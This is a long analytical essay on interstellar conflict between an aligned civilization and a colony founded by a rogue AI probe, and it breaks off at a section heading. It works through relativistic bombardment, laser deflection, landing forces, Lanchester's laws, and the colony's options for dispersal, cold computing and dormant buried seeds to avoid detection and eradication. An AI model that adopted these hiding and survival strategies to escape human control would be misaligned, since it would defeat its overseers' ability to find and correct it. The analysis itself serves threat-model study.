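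Their calculations stop at half of light speed. At 0.9, each grain carries about 63 times as much energy as at 0.2, and the route is more than twice as long. If erosion simply grows with energy, the projectile loses between 7 and 24 centimeters. This is probably an overestimate, since faster particles deposit more of their energy deep in the material. The true figure is uncertain because, according to *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020), no theory exists of how dust grains strike a solid at such speeds. The paper calls the front shield the most vulnerable part of the ship. Karlušić (2017), in a *Comment to* the paper by Hoang and colleagues, argued that they had set the threshold for gas damage too low, which would make gas less harmful than they thought.

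Losing 24 centimeters would destroy a pellet but not a ten-meter rod. sgeos considers splitting a projectile into gram-sized pieces, each with kinetic energy equal to 131 kilotons of TNT at 0.99 of light speed. The pieces would have to cross most of the distance inside a larger carrier and separate near the target, much as Millidge suggests.

Small projectiles also arrive late. Hoang (2017), in *Relativistic Gas Drag on Dust Grains and Implications*, found that gas slows fast-moving bodies less than the classical formula implies. *Electromagnetic forces on a relativistic spacecraft in the interstellar medium* (2017) nevertheless estimates that a gram-scale craft would reach Alpha Centauri about two hours late after a 20-year flight, though the paper's formula gives closer to 12 minutes. The Earth moves more than 20,000 kilometers in 12 minutes, well over its diameter, so an unsteered pellet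 would miss a planet unless the attacker knew the density of the gas very well. Measurements of the gas toward Alpha Centauri are accurate only to within about a factor of two. The iron rod has thousands of times more mass behind each square centimeter of its front, so it would be only about a tenth of a second late at the same speed. Drag hardly matters for large bodies, and *Analytical Scaling of Relativistic Drag in the Interstellar Medium* (2026) likewise treats it as a problem of heat and materials, not propulsion.

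Heat matters because it makes the projectile visible. Millidge expects attackers to keep projectiles extremely cold and dark. This could work between galaxies, where by sgeos' figures the gas is some ten million times thinner than between stars. Extending the heating formula of Hoang and colleagues to 0.9 of light speed, with a tenth of a hydrogen atom per cubic centimeter, gives about 17 kilowatts on each square meter of the projectile's front. That could warm the surface to around 700 kelvin. The projectile's motion concentrates the glow forward and shifts it toward visible light, so from straight ahead it looks like a faint source at about 3,200 kelvin. At a distance of one light-month, a telescope with a square kilometer of mirror would catch at best a few photons a second from it.

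So stealth gets harder at short range. Millidge similarly says that when projectiles enter a galaxy's halo, the denser matter would cause disturbances that an alert defender could notice. But he also thinks the noise inside a galaxy might make the projectiles harder to stop. The rod comes almost exactly from the direction of the Sun, so the Sun's glare would hide it from a telescope near the target. But a telescope 30 AU to one side would see the rod a third of a degree away from the Sun.

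### How much warning

If the defender sees the launch, its warning time is the projectile's travel time minus light's travel time. This equals d(1/v − 1) years, where d is the distance in light-years and v is the projectile's speed as a fraction of light speed. In the standard case of 10 light-years, the warning is 1.1 years at 0.9 of light speed and 37 days at 0.99.

The colony may well miss the launch, because if the aligned side spread the energy for one rod over a day, the launcher would use only about 35 trillionths of the Sun's output. The warning then depends on where the colony first sees the rod. Suppose the rod is one light-hour away when it gives off the light that reveals it. That light takes 3,600 seconds to reach the colony, and the rod takes 4,000, so the defender has 400 seconds. (The critique by Space-Warfare-Analysis allows about 4,000 seconds, which is the flight time without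 the light's delay.) A laser fired at once meets the rod 190 seconds later, 210 seconds before impact.

The table repeats this calculation for other distances. The last column shows the sideways speed that would make the rod miss its target by 100 kilometers.

| Where the defender first sees it | Warning | Time left when a laser can first hit it | Sideways speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One light-hour away | 6 min 40 s | 3 min 30 s | 475 m/s |
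| One light-day away | 2 h 40 min | 1 h 24 min | 20 m/s |
| One light-month away | 3.3 days | 1.8 days | 0.7 m/s |
| At launch, ten light-years away | 1.1 years | 7 months | 5 mm/s |

Outlying sensors can detect a projectile that telescopes at home would miss, but they cannot give more warning than the table lists, because their signals also travel at light speed. A station one light-month out that detects the rod passing gives the colony 3.3 days of warning.

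### Turning a projectile aside

sgeos regards interception as extraordinarily difficult, because the defender must either match the projectile's speed or put a barrier exactly in its path. Millidge's answer is that a nudge is enough. Space-Warfare-Analysis objects that the nudge is expensive: giving a million-tonne slug 25 meters per second of sideways speed would take about 10^20 joules. Yet that slug carries about a million times more energy at 0.9 of light speed, so the objection leaves the defender's advantage intact. The figure also looks too high. Even the pressure of light, a very inefficient way to push, would do it for less than a fifth of that.

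A better objection is that most of the defender's light may miss. Changing the ten-tonne rod's velocity by 20 meters per second when it is first seen a light-day away takes about 1.4 × 10^14 joules of light on the rod, less than a millionth of the rod's energy. But the rod is 9 AU away when the beam reaches it. At that distance, a mirror one kilometer wide makes a spot 1.7 kilometers in radius, while the rod's front covers about an eighth of a square meter. The defender would have to fire 9 × 10^21 joules, eight times what the attacker put into the rod. With a mirror 100 kilometers wide, the defender needs only a ten-thousandth of that energy, and the attacker has used about 1,200 times more energy than the defender.

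The cost ratio k is about 0.1 with the small mirror and 1,200 with the large one. These figures assume that the defender tracks the rod perfectly and can make all the light push sideways. But they leave out two effects that would help the defender. Boiling the rod's surface typically pushes it thousands of times harder per joule than light alone, and the rod's own speed makes an oncoming beam 19 times as intense on its surface. A colony with very large mirrors could therefore quite plausibly deflect rods with relatively little energy, but a colony 20 years old may not have such mirrors.

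The attacker's best reply is to steer the rod. In the same example, the defender aims using light that left the rod 25 hours before the beam arrives. If the rod changes its sideways speed by one meter per second at random moments, it could be 90 kilometers from where the defender expects it. Covering that whole area would take about 30 million times as much laser energy with the large mirror. The defender has to either wait until the rod is close, when the required push is much greater, or keep laser stations far out along the approach, where the delay is seconds. The rod can't dodge forever, because its thrusters have limited propellant. Still, steering turns the comfortable advantage Millidge gives the defender into a close contest.

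Dust could shift the advantage back to the defender. A rod moving at 0.9 of light speed releases energy equal to 28 kilotons of TNT for each gram of dust it hits. A screen with ten milligrams of dust per square meter would boil the iron rod if the rod absorbed all the energy. The vapor would keep flying at 0.9 of light speed, so the screen has to be far enough from the target for the vapor to spread out. If the rod breaks up one light-day away and the vapor spreads at a kilometer per second, only about a millionth of it hits a target 200 kilometers wide.

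A cloud wide enough to shield that target weighs about 300 tonnes, but the defender must place it at the right moment because the target orbits its star. A permanent screen covering every approach from the Sun's direction, out to one Earth-Sun distance from the colony's star, would take about 7 × 10^14 tonnes. That is less than one percent of the mass of the thinnest full swarm, but 350,000 times the colony's two billion tonnes.

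An attacker can also clear dust from the path of its projectiles. Hoang and colleagues suggest flying one craft ahead of another to sweep the dust away, and Centauri Dreams' *Lasers* (2012) discusses lasers that would clear the space in front of a probe. A first wave of projectiles could use up the dust before a second wave arrives. Decoys would help less than they might seem to, because they need as much launch energy per kilogram as real projectiles, and light ones would lag behind or wear away unless the attacker released them near the end of the flight.

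### What bombardment can achieve

The two-billion-tonne colony is 21 years old and doubles every year. One iron rod carries as much energy as the colony collects in eight days. If the colony has a 100-kilometer mirror and first sees unsteered rods a light-day out, they arrive 2 hours 40 minutes later. At the energy per rod worked out above, what it collects in that time would turn away about 16 of them. A salvo of a thousand would overwhelm it unless it had stored energy in advance.

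Whether the aligned side can launch a thousand rods depends on its own growth. With today's energy use and a launcher that is 50 percent efficient, it could launch about one rod every four years. If its industry had doubled every year since the rogue probe left, it could power about nine launches a second by the time it saw the landing. Bombardment could then cripple a young colony, and projectiles that find their own targets would do this better than beams aimed using old images. But destroying the colony would require hitting every working factory. The aligned side would wait 21 years to see the result, and by then a colony left with a thousandth of its industry would have regrown. The aligned side would therefore have to launch later waves before it knew what the first had done.

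A mature colony with a regular Dyson swarm is more exposed than a young one. Beams are an excellent weapon against the swarm, but rods are a poor one because each rod punches a small hole in a thin film and carries most of its energy out the other side. Boiling away a swarm of 10^20 kilograms takes about two seconds of the Sun's output, and the much heavier swarm that Armstrong and Sandberg describe takes about an hour. With one percent of the Sun's output and perfect aim, the aligned side could destroy the heavier swarm in four days.

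The colony could also fire on the Sun's swarm and on the Earth, whose position is predictable. A beam arrives without warning, so the side that fires first may destroy much of the other's ability to fire back. Jervis asked whether a side is better off striking first or waiting, given the forces it already has. For two regular swarms ten light-years apart, striking first seems better. Millidge advises keeping hidden weapons for a second strike, which would reduce the incentive to strike first but not remove it. The aligned side has more to lose from an exchange of fire, because a rogue AI doesn't need a living planet.

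A prepared colony would put its essential industry behind meters of rock rather than in a regular swarm, on orbits that change every few years, with large mirrors, distant sensors and dust toward the Sun. An attacker using beams could then need decades of a star's output to do serious damage. Some steered projectiles would still get through, but each would have to find a worthwhile target among many dull ones. Millidge's small edge for the defender is a reasonable guess for this case, though the cost ratio could be anything from below one to several thousand, depending mainly on how large the mirrors are and how well the projectiles dodge. Preparing also means giving up the large, bright collectors that would let the colony grow fastest, so even a bombardment that destroys little may slow it down.

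## Landing a force in a system the colony already holds

Bombardment can wreck a colony's industry, but it can't search the wreckage or hold the star afterward. To eradicate or capture the colony, the aligned side has to put machines into the system and keep them there. A projectile at 0.9 of light speed covers the distance between Neptune's orbit and the Sun in under five hours, but a landing force has to stop. Its braking method largely determines how fast it can travel, what resources it needs and how early the colony can detect it.

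### Ways to slow down

A launcher at home can give a ship its speed, so the ship needs an engine only for braking. But the fuel for that engine has to make the trip too, and the launcher has to accelerate it along with everything else. If the ship travels at a fraction β of light speed and its exhaust leaves at a fraction βₑ, then the mass ratio, meaning the mass before braking divided by the mass after it, is

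R = ((1 + β)/(1 − β))^(1/(2βₑ))

Fusion could provide an exhaust speed of about a tenth of light speed at most. For a ship travelling at half light speed, that gives a ratio of 3^5, or 243, so the aligned side would have to launch 243 tonnes for every tonne that arrives. Halving the exhaust speed would square the ratio, to about 59,000.

At 0.9 of light speed the same engine needs a mass ratio of 19^5, about 2.5 million, so a force that brakes with fusion can't practically travel as fast as the standard case assumes. An ideal antimatter rocket, which turned all its fuel into light and sent it all forward, could brake from that speed with 4.4 tonnes per tonne landed, but nobody knows how to aim gamma rays that well. The fusion force would travel at half light speed and arrive after 20 years rather than 11. If it leaves as soon as the colony's landing becomes visible, the colony has 30 years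 to build before it arrives, instead of 21. With a doubling time of one year, the colony would have a trillion tonnes of industry by then rather than two billion.

A magnetic sail brakes a ship without fuel. It is a loop of superconducting wire whose magnetic field turns back protons in the thin gas between the stars, and each proton takes away a little of the ship's momentum. The aerospace engineers Robert Zubrin and Dana Andrews worked out the idea around 1990. The physicist Gros (2017), in *Universal scaling relation for magnetic sails*, simulated the paths of protons through such a field and found the earlier estimates too optimistic. Andrews and Zubrin had calculated that one loop would stop as many protons as a solid disc 75 times its size, but Gros found that the figure was 18 times. He also found that protons pass almost straight through the field if the current in the loop is below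 a critical value, which is proportional to the ship's speed. One ship that Zubrin and Andrews had proposed to brake from a tenth of light speed would have a current right at that value and would barely slow down.

Gros then designed a ship that can stop at Proxima Centauri, 4.2 light-years away, after traveling at a tenth of light speed. Its sail is a loop 1,600 kilometers in radius and makes up roughly half of the ship's 1,500 tonnes, so about two tonnes must be launched for every tonne of everything else. Braking takes about 19 years of the 58-year trip. A fusion rocket would do nearly as well at that speed, launching 2.7 tonnes per tonne landed, and the sail's advantage appears only at higher speeds. If his formulas still hold at half light speed, which his simulations did not test, a 14,000-tonne ship with a 3,000-kilometer loop would lose nine-tenths of its speed over the last light-year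 or so, adding about two years to the trip. A fusion rocket could remove the remaining speed. This combination would launch a little over three tonnes per tonne landed, compared with 243 for a fusion rocket alone.

The sail depends on the density of the gas, though. Gros gives typical densities of 0.05 to 0.2 protons per cubic centimeter within about 15 light-years of the Sun. In the emptier region beyond, the density falls to about 0.005, and the loop would have to be some 20 times wider. The loop's superconducting wire must also stay cold. By his heat-balance formula, a wire that works at 90 kelvin has to stay at least 14 AU from a Sun-like star, and one that works at 30 kelvin about 120 AU. The sail can therefore deliver a force only to the outer part of a system.

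Electric sails work on a related principle but use charged wires instead of a magnetic loop. *Propulsion of Spacecrafts to Relativistic Speeds Using Natural Astrophysical Sources* (2020) cites a 2016 calculation by Perakis and Hein that an electric sail could slow a ten-tonne craft from a twentieth of light speed over a few decades.

The target star can also slow an arriving sail. Heller and Hippke (2017), in *Deceleration of high-velocity interstellar photon sails into bound orbits at α Centauri*, simulated a sail as light as graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, that dives toward the star and is slowed by its light and gravity together. They found that Alpha Centauri's three stars could stop a sail arriving at up to 4.6 percent of light speed, after a trip of 95 years to the first of them. The sail would be 316 meters on a side, carry about ten grams and endure forces up to 1,600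 times Earth's gravity. Heller, Hippke and Kervella (2017), in *Optimized trajectories to the nearest stars using lightweight high-velocity photon sails*, found a better path that raised the limit to 5.7 percent, and calculated limits for thousands of other stars. Epsilon Eridani, 10.5 light-years away and half as bright as the Sun, could stop a sail arriving at no more than 2.9 percent of light speed, after a trip of 363 years. For the Sun-like star of the standard case, their formula gives 3.9 percent and about 260 years.

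| Way of braking | Speed before braking | Travel time over ten light-years | Tonnes launched per tonne landed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion rocket | 0.5 of light speed | 20 years | 243 |
| Fusion rocket | 0.9 | 11 years | 2.5 million |
| Ideal antimatter rocket | 0.9 | 11 years | 4.4 |
| Magnetic sail | 0.1 | about 115 years | about 2 |
| Magnetic sail, then fusion rocket | 0.5 | about 22 years | about 3 |
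| Light sail braked by the star | 0.04 | about 260 years | 9 to 90 |

The light sail suits an empty system much better than an occupied one. To stop, the fragile sheet has to pass within five stellar radii of the star, through the part of the system where the colony has most of its collectors. The times for rockets leave out braking, which can add from a few months to several years.

### Why the colony sees it coming

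A rocket brakes by firing its exhaust toward its destination, and Wiblin compares the plume to a giant beacon. He calls invasion fleets the least promising of the three weapons he considers, at least early in a war. A ship braking from half light speed at a tenth of Earth's gravity starts its burn 1.5 light-years out and needs 5.6 years to stop, so the first light from the burn reaches the colony about four years before the ship does. Braking at full Earth gravity cuts the warning to five months, but the engine must then produce about 150 megawatts for every kilogram of the ship, fuel included, and the ship must handle the resulting waste heat.

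In 1995 Zubrin estimated how far away such ships could be detected, as Centauri Dreams' *Our View of a Decelerating Magsail* (2015) reports. He found that a first-class amateur telescope could photograph the exhaust of a million-ton antimatter rocket from one light-year away, and that the Hubble Space Telescope could detect it from about 300. A magnetic sail gives off radio waves as charged particles spiral in its field. Zubrin calculated that an orbiting antenna six kilometers wide could pick up a fusion ship 400 light-years away as it braked from a tenth of light speed. *Searching for technosignatures in exoplanetary systems with current and future missions* (2022) also bases its claim that visible light from a fusion drive might be detectable for hundreds of light-years on his work, so the two sources are not independent. The 2022 paper adds that nobody has yet worked out the limits for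 real instruments.

Two other effects can make an approaching ship more conspicuous. Relativity can amplify the light of a ship's plume as it brakes toward the observer, according to *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022). At half light speed, a source heading straight for the colony looks nine times as bright as it would at rest. A magnetic sail might also push up a shock wave in the gas ahead of it, which would glow in wavelengths from visible light to X-rays, according to *Novel Technosignatures* (2020). Gros is less sure that such a shock would form. All of this comes from the search for alien technology, a field that mixes mature and speculative ideas, according to *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026). But a colony has a much easier task than an astronomer looking for aliens, because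 it knows which star the attack will come from and the ships have to stop within a light-year or two of its telescopes.

### What a landing costs

To land a billion tonnes with fusion rockets, the aligned side would have to launch 243 billion tonnes at half light speed, which takes 3.4 × 10^30 joules. That is about two and a half hours of the Sun's total output if the launcher is perfectly efficient, or ten days if only one percent of the energy reaches the ships. A civilization with a full Dyson swarm could easily supply that much energy.

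A civilization that is still growing may be able to launch such a force. If its industry has doubled every year since the rogue probe left, launching the billion-tonne force once the colony's landing becomes visible would take its entire output for a little over two years. A million-tonne force would take about two days.

The attacker's energy disadvantage per kilogram is a worse problem than the total energy it needs. Landing each kilogram by fusion rocket takes at least 3.4 × 10^18 joules. If the colony needs around 100 megajoules to make a kilogram of machinery, a rough figure for today's industrial goods, the attacker uses 34 billion times as much energy per kilogram as the defender. With the magnetic sail and rocket combined, the ratio is still about 500 million. An attacker that ships its whole army from home can therefore win only while the colony is extremely small. Otherwise it has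 to land a seed and grow the army there, much as the colony grew.

It is also hard for the landing force to grow. The colony can see the ships coming for years. They arrive with whatever survived the trip and start to build in a system where the colony already has mines and factories. Machines that can replicate are also more delicate than iron rods, so the colony needs less energy to disable them.

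### Racing from a beachhead

The best place to land is probably the outer system, which has plenty of ice and rock and where the colony has the least reason to have built anything. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, doubts that newcomers would get far, because arriving seeds are tiny and fragile while the defenders already control the local material. Another reader replied that the same advantage has made invasions on Earth harder without preventing all of them, and that heavy bombing can reduce it. Both accept that some systems might end up with two footholds, and the first expects the resulting wars to be intense.

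If the landed force and the colony double at the same rate, the ratio between their masses stays constant. In the year-30 case, a million-tonne force faces a trillion-tonne colony, which puts it 20 doublings behind. It still has about a millionth of the colony's mass 17 years later, when the colony finishes its swarm and has taken nearly all the starlight. A force that doubled twice as fast would have only about a tenth of the colony's mass by then. If the colony doubled only every five years, it would have just 64,000 tonnes when the force arrived, and a million-tonne force would already outweigh it 15 to one.

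Power is the newcomer's weak point. At 100 AU, sunlight is 10,000 times fainter than on Earth, so the seeds would have to run on fusion or on power sent from home. A laser array like those that could bombard the colony could also power a friendly receiver. On Lubin's assumptions about efficiency, an array 34,000 kilometers wide near the Sun would send as much power as the trillion-tonne colony collects, while covering about four billionths of a sphere around the Sun. The beam would have to leave home ten years before the seeds needed it, so the beam and the seeds would follow a schedule agreed before the ships left. Receivers for that much power would be thousands of kilometers wide, which makes them good targets.

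The colony would also attack the beachhead. With half of its power reaching the projectiles, the trillion-tonne colony could throw a ten-tonne rod at half light speed every six minutes, and each would reach a site at 100 AU in a little over a day. A force that landed on a single comet would not last long. If the billion tonnes landed as a million separate 1,000-tonne seeds, the colony would need one rod for each, provided it could find them all. At its initial rate of fire, that would take about 11 years. The colony's industry doubles yearly, so if the seeds are still setting up and can't copy themselves, it would destroy them all in about three years. If the seeds also double yearly from the first day, the two rates of growth cancel and it would take the full 11 years.

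So a landing would depend on bombarding the colony first. The aligned side could launch projectiles at 0.9 of light speed nine years after the ships, so that they hit just before the ships arrive, while the colony's telescopes and mirrors are still occupied with the landing force. If the bombardment spared only a thousandth of the colony, a billion-tonne force would face a billion tonnes of surviving industry, much of it damaged. The landing would be worth the effort because of the position it gained. Wiblin describes replicators inside enemy territory as the attacker's ideal, because they can strike with much shorter delays.

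### Lanchester's laws

How much numbers matter depends on how the two sides fight. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer who wrote about air combat during the First World War, described two cases. In the first, fighters meet one at a time, as in a row of duels, and each side's strength is its number multiplied by the quality of each fighter. This is the linear law. In the second, everyone can shoot at everyone, so a larger force not only has more shooters but also spreads the enemy's fire more thinly. If A and B are the sizes of the two forces and α and β the rates at which each unit destroys enemies, then

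dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

It follows that αA² − βB² stays constant through the battle, and the side with the larger term wins. Strength grows with the square of numbers, which gives the square law its name. A force outnumbered ten to one by equal opponents loses everything under both laws, but it first destroys a tenth of the larger force under the linear law and only half a percent under the square law.

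The table applies this to a landing 30 years after the colony began, with a tenth of the colony's mass in its defenses. The last two columns show how much better each landed tonne must be than each defending tonne for the two sides to be evenly matched.

| Landed force | Colony's defenses | Linear law | Square law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tonnes | 100 billion tonnes (doubling yearly) | 100,000 times | 10 billion times |
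| 1 billion tonnes | 100 billion tonnes (doubling yearly) | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 1 billion tonnes | 100 million tonnes (doubling yearly, after bombardment destroyed 99.9 percent) | 1/10 | 1/100 |
| 1 million tonnes | 6,400 tonnes (doubling every five years) | 1/156 | 1/24,000 |

A technical lead might make a machine several times as effective as its opponent, or perhaps a hundred times as effective against a careless one. A ten-thousandfold advantage would require something like a relativistic projectile fired at an undefended factory, and neither side would leave its factories undefended for long.

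Several of Lanchester's assumptions fail in space. He assumed that each side knows where its targets are. If the attacker can't see its targets and has to fire into the general area, the chance of a hit depends on how many targets are there, and the result moves back toward the linear law. He also assumed that whole forces are in range of each other. In a colony spread over 100 AU, a message takes 14 hours to get from the center to the edge and a ship takes much longer, so a landed force fights only the part of the colony near it. Both failures help the smaller side. The equations above also leave out reinforcement, but this matters less. If both forces grow at the same rate g, the equations become dA/dt = gA − βB and dB/dt = gB − αA, and dividing out the common growth gives back the original pair, so the same side wins in the same time. Only a difference in growth rates changes the outcome,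 and in a contested system the colony would normally grow faster because it is closer to the star's light.

### Does strength fade with distance?

The economist Kenneth Boulding argued in *Conflict and Defense* (1962) that a state's power declines steadily as it fights further from home, because it has to move and supply its forces over the whole distance. He called the rate of decline the loss-of-strength gradient. A state with strength S at home that loses g per mile can bring S − gx to bear x miles away, and it dominates wherever that is more than its rival can bring.

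Between stars, the gradient has a different shape. A ship coasts through empty space without using fuel, so apart from wear from dust and gas, launching and stopping a force takes about as much energy over 100 light-years as over ten, and most of the loss comes at those two stages. But distance also gives the colony time to grow. If a force leaves on seeing the landing and travels at half light speed, each extra light-year gives the colony three more years, one while the news travels and two while the force does. If the colony doubles yearly, the landed force's relative strength falls eightfold with each light-year. Beyond about 16 light-years, extra distance no longer weakens a force of a given size relative to the colony, because the colony will have finished its swarm before the force arrives.

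Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense* (*Space and Defense*), disagrees with most writers on interstellar war. Military theorists since the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz have mostly held that defense is the stronger form of war. Kleitz argues that this was true on the ground but does not extend to space. Space is transparent and remote, so the defender loses its nearby supply bases, hiding places and fortified positions. Attacks there are also less likely to run out of strength before reaching their goal. He concludes that the advantage goes to whoever takes the initiative, and that a defender should answer an attack with immediate counterattacks, which he calls a "parallel offensive".

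He is writing about conflict between states, which he thinks deterrence and arms control can keep in check. The factories there are on Earth, and both sides are far from their supplies when they fight in orbit. Even in that setting the point is contested. Townsend (2020) argued in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* that the balance in orbit will tilt toward defense as countries launch more satellite constellations.

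One of Kleitz's three losses doesn't apply around another star, because the colony lives next to its supply base while the attacker's is ten light-years away. The colony can also fortify, since a star system has plenty of rock to dig into. His point about transparency still applies, but it hurts the attacker most, because a braking fleet is easy to see. The colony should worry more about his point on culmination. An attacker that supplies itself from local ice and sunlight has no supply line to outrun, so its attack can gather strength for as long as it survives. Immediate counterattack is also good advice for a colony that sees a beachhead forming, because every year of delay lets the attacker double in size.

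### Many stars against one

The aligned side may eventually hold many stars while the colony holds one. The condition A > kD from the start then becomes a count of stars. Suppose each star has the same output, the colony spends a share d of its output on defense, and each aligned star spends a share s on the attack. The attack succeeds when N stars take part, where

N = kd/s

| Cost ratio k | Colony's share d | Each aligned star's share s | Stars needed |
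|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 2 |
| 5 | 100% | 10% | 50 |
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100% | 1% | 10,000 |

The last row is within reach of a civilization that has spread for a few centuries. By the count Zubrin used, there are about 100,000 stars within 200 light-years of the Sun, so 10,000 lie within roughly 90. Most are much dimmer than the Sun, so the aligned side would need correspondingly more of them, and it would have to time launches from stars at very different distances. Still, a colony that stays at one star can't hold out indefinitely against a neighbor that keeps growing, unless k is enormous or the neighbor loses interest. The defensive rule in *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* is to mobilize enough resources to beat whatever someone could build from the rest. That rule applies to the rogue colony too,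 and would push it to claim more stars.

A k of 100 assumes that beams, projectiles and locally grown machines do nearly all the fighting. If the attacker had to match the colony tonne for tonne with shipped machines, k would be near 34 billion. If each attacking star then devoted one percent of its resources to the war, even all the stars in the Milky Way would be too few to defeat a colony that devoted everything to defense.

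The value of k is not fixed either. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined models of several kinds of conflict, including invasion and cyberattack. They found that growing investment by both sides tends to favor the offense when investment is low and the defense when it is high, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

If both sides increase their spending in the same proportion, the number of landers that get through can rise at first and then fall to zero. Suppose the colony guards a sphere 100 AU in radius with laser stations, each of which destroys every lander that comes within 10 AU of it. Covering the whole sphere takes about 400 stations. The aligned side sends as many landers as there are stations, and they arrive at random points on the sphere. With 40 of each, nine-tenths of the sphere is open and 36 landers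 get through. With 200 of each, 100 get through, and with 400 of each, none do. Real stations would miss some landers, and the colony would want several layers of stations, but more layers only move the turning point to a higher level of spending.

If landings follow this pattern, k is low for a young colony with gaps in its defenses and rises as the colony fills them. An aligned side that waits until it holds 10,000 stars would attack when k is highest, and the number of stars it needs could grow faster than the number it has. Against a colony with a few dozen stations, the same side might need only the Sun. A handful of landers would give it a foothold, but they would still have to outgrow whatever the colony sent after them.

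## Dispersal, hiding and the difference between crippling and eradicating

During its head start, the colony can arrange its industry so that even if an attack wrecks nearly all of it, enough survives to regrow. Bombardment or a landing would then cripple the colony without eradicating it. These preparations slow the colony's growth, its computing or both, so it has to decide how much of either to give up for safety.

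### What dispersal costs

A colony built for the fastest growth puts thin collectors close to the star, with its factories and computers beside them. Sunlight at Mercury's distance is almost seven times as strong as at Earth's, and short distances make deliveries quick. The colony also keeps every machine working, since idle machines don't help build more. An attacker ten light-years away can guess where all this is from the star's brightness and the orbits of its planets, so the fastest-growing colony is also the easiest to hit.

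Collectors farther from the star receive less light. The table assumes that, at the Earth's distance from the Sun, Binder's plastic-film collector takes three hours to gather as much energy as was used to make it, and adjusts that time for the sunlight at other distances.

| Distance from a Sun-like star | Sunlight compared with the Earth's | Time for a collector to repay its energy | One-way message to the star |
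|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 AU (Mercury) | 6.7 times | 27 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 30 AU (Neptune) | 1/900 | 4 months | 4 hours |
| 100 AU | 1/10,000 | 3.4 years | 14 hours |
| 10,000 AU (comet cloud) | 1/100 million | 34,000 years | 58 days |

Fusion would let the outer sites run without sunlight, but fusion plants are complicated to copy, and Freitas's replicator was slow largely because it had to gather fusion fuel.

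Rock protects well against beams, so a factory inside an asteroid already has a shield. But the asteroid follows a predictable orbit and is heavy to move. One a kilometer wide weighs about a billion tonnes. To change its speed by 100 meters per second, the colony could throw off one percent of the asteroid's mass at ten kilometers per second. That takes about 5 × 10^17 joules, which a two-billion-tonne colony collects in five and a half minutes. A colony of that size could move hundreds of such asteroids in a day if it had the engines.

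Rock doesn't stop a relativistic rod, so the colony also needs many separate sites, each able to make everything the others can. If the smallest complete factory weighs 1,000 tonnes, a two-billion-tonne colony can split into at most two million factories. An aligned side that can launch nine rods a second could launch one at each factory in under three days. Splitting up therefore protects the colony only if the attacker doesn't know where the factories are.

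Reserves slow the colony down too. If a colony that doubles yearly puts a tenth of its output into idle stores from the start, after 21 years it has lost about two doublings and is roughly a quarter of the size it would otherwise be. It does much better to wait until then, when it could make 10,000 seeds of 1,000 tonnes each from half a percent of its mass and would replace that mass in less than three days.

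Sending the seeds away takes longer than making them. At 474 kilometers per second they cover 100 AU a year, so they need a century to get 10,000 AU from the star. Launching all 10,000 seeds at that speed would take about eight days of the colony's power, not counting the fuel to stop. If the colony waits to launch until it sees an invasion fleet braking, about four years before the ships arrive, its seeds will be only 400 AU out when the fighting starts. Projectiles don't need to brake, so they may leave the colony no time to launch.

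A computer that stays cold to avoid detection is slow. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy proportional to temperature, so a computer at 30 kelvin needs, at best, a tenth of the energy per bit erased that one at 300 kelvin does. But each square meter of its surface sheds only a ten-thousandth as much heat, so the same radiator supports a thousandth of the computing. An AI with parts in the comet cloud would also wait almost four months for a reply from the inner system.

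### When nobody steers the swarm

Random orbits protect a small colony better than a large one, because objects on random orbits collide more often as their number grows. *Ground to Dust* (2025), a study of swarms of artificial objects around stars, estimates the typical time between collisions for each object as one orbital period divided by the covering factor, the fraction of the star's light that the swarm blocks. At Mercury's distance from a Sun-like star, where an orbit takes 88 days, each collector would collide about once in 240 years if the swarm blocked a thousandth of the light, and about once in three months if it blocked nearly all of it.

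The two-billion-tonne colony blocks so little light that its collectors could orbit at random for billions of years without destroying each other. A full swarm has to steer every collector or keep them all in orderly belts, and only a limited number of belts fit around a star without crossing. *Dust to Dust* (2026) concludes that a full swarm on random orbits would destroy itself at once without steering. The collapse can happen faster than the simple formula predicts, since even a tiny fragment moves fast enough to shatter a large object.

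An attacker might therefore cripple a mature colony with much less energy than it would take to vaporize the swarm. A beam that ruined the electronics would leave the collectors unable to steer. How soon they would start to collide is uncertain. Orderly orbits drift apart slowly, and *Ground to Dust* estimates that Jupiter's pull would take a few hundred thousand years to destroy a swarm in Earth's orbit. Projectiles that scattered debris across the belts would speed this up, though if the collectors were very thin film, fragments might only punch holes in them. Either way, the aligned side would be left with a cloud of dust instead of a power supply it might have captured, and the colony's buried factories would remain.

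### Heat gives working industry away

A factory turns nearly all the energy it uses into heat and has to radiate it. A full Dyson swarm gives off almost the whole output of its star as heat, which is why Dyson suggested in 1960 that astronomers look for infrared light from such swarms. If building machinery takes 100 megajoules per kilogram, even a 1,000-tonne factory that copies itself once a year gives off at least three megawatts.

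Suppose such a factory works at room temperature in the comet cloud, 10,000 AU out. A cooled infrared telescope in the inner system with a mirror one kilometer wide would catch about eight photons a second from it. If the system is as dusty as ours, the glow of the dust would add tens of thousands more, and the telescope would need to watch the right spot for several hours to detect the factory confidently. The telescope could distinguish about 10^17 spots across the sky. With a trillion-pixel camera, one telescope could check them all in about 40 years, and a thousand telescopes could do it in two weeks. A side that holds the inner system would have enough light and raw material to build a thousand telescopes.

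The factory could spread its heat through a comet five kilometers wide and warm the surface only to about 30 kelvin. That would make the factory harder to pick out, but the comet would still give off thousands of times as much heat as an untouched one of the same size. To blend in, the factory would have to cut its power drastically. At a thousand watts, it would take about 3,000 years to make one copy of itself.

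A dormant seed doesn't have this problem. A clock and a simple receiver could run on the heat from about ten grams of americium-241, the radioactive metal in many smoke detectors. That amount gives off roughly a watt, and its heat output halves every 430 years. A comet two kilometers wide at 10,000 AU absorbs about 40 watts of sunlight, so a seed buried inside would barely warm it. Nobody knows how long such a seed would keep working. It would have to survive centuries of radiation and decay and then build a factory without help.

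### What a search would have to find

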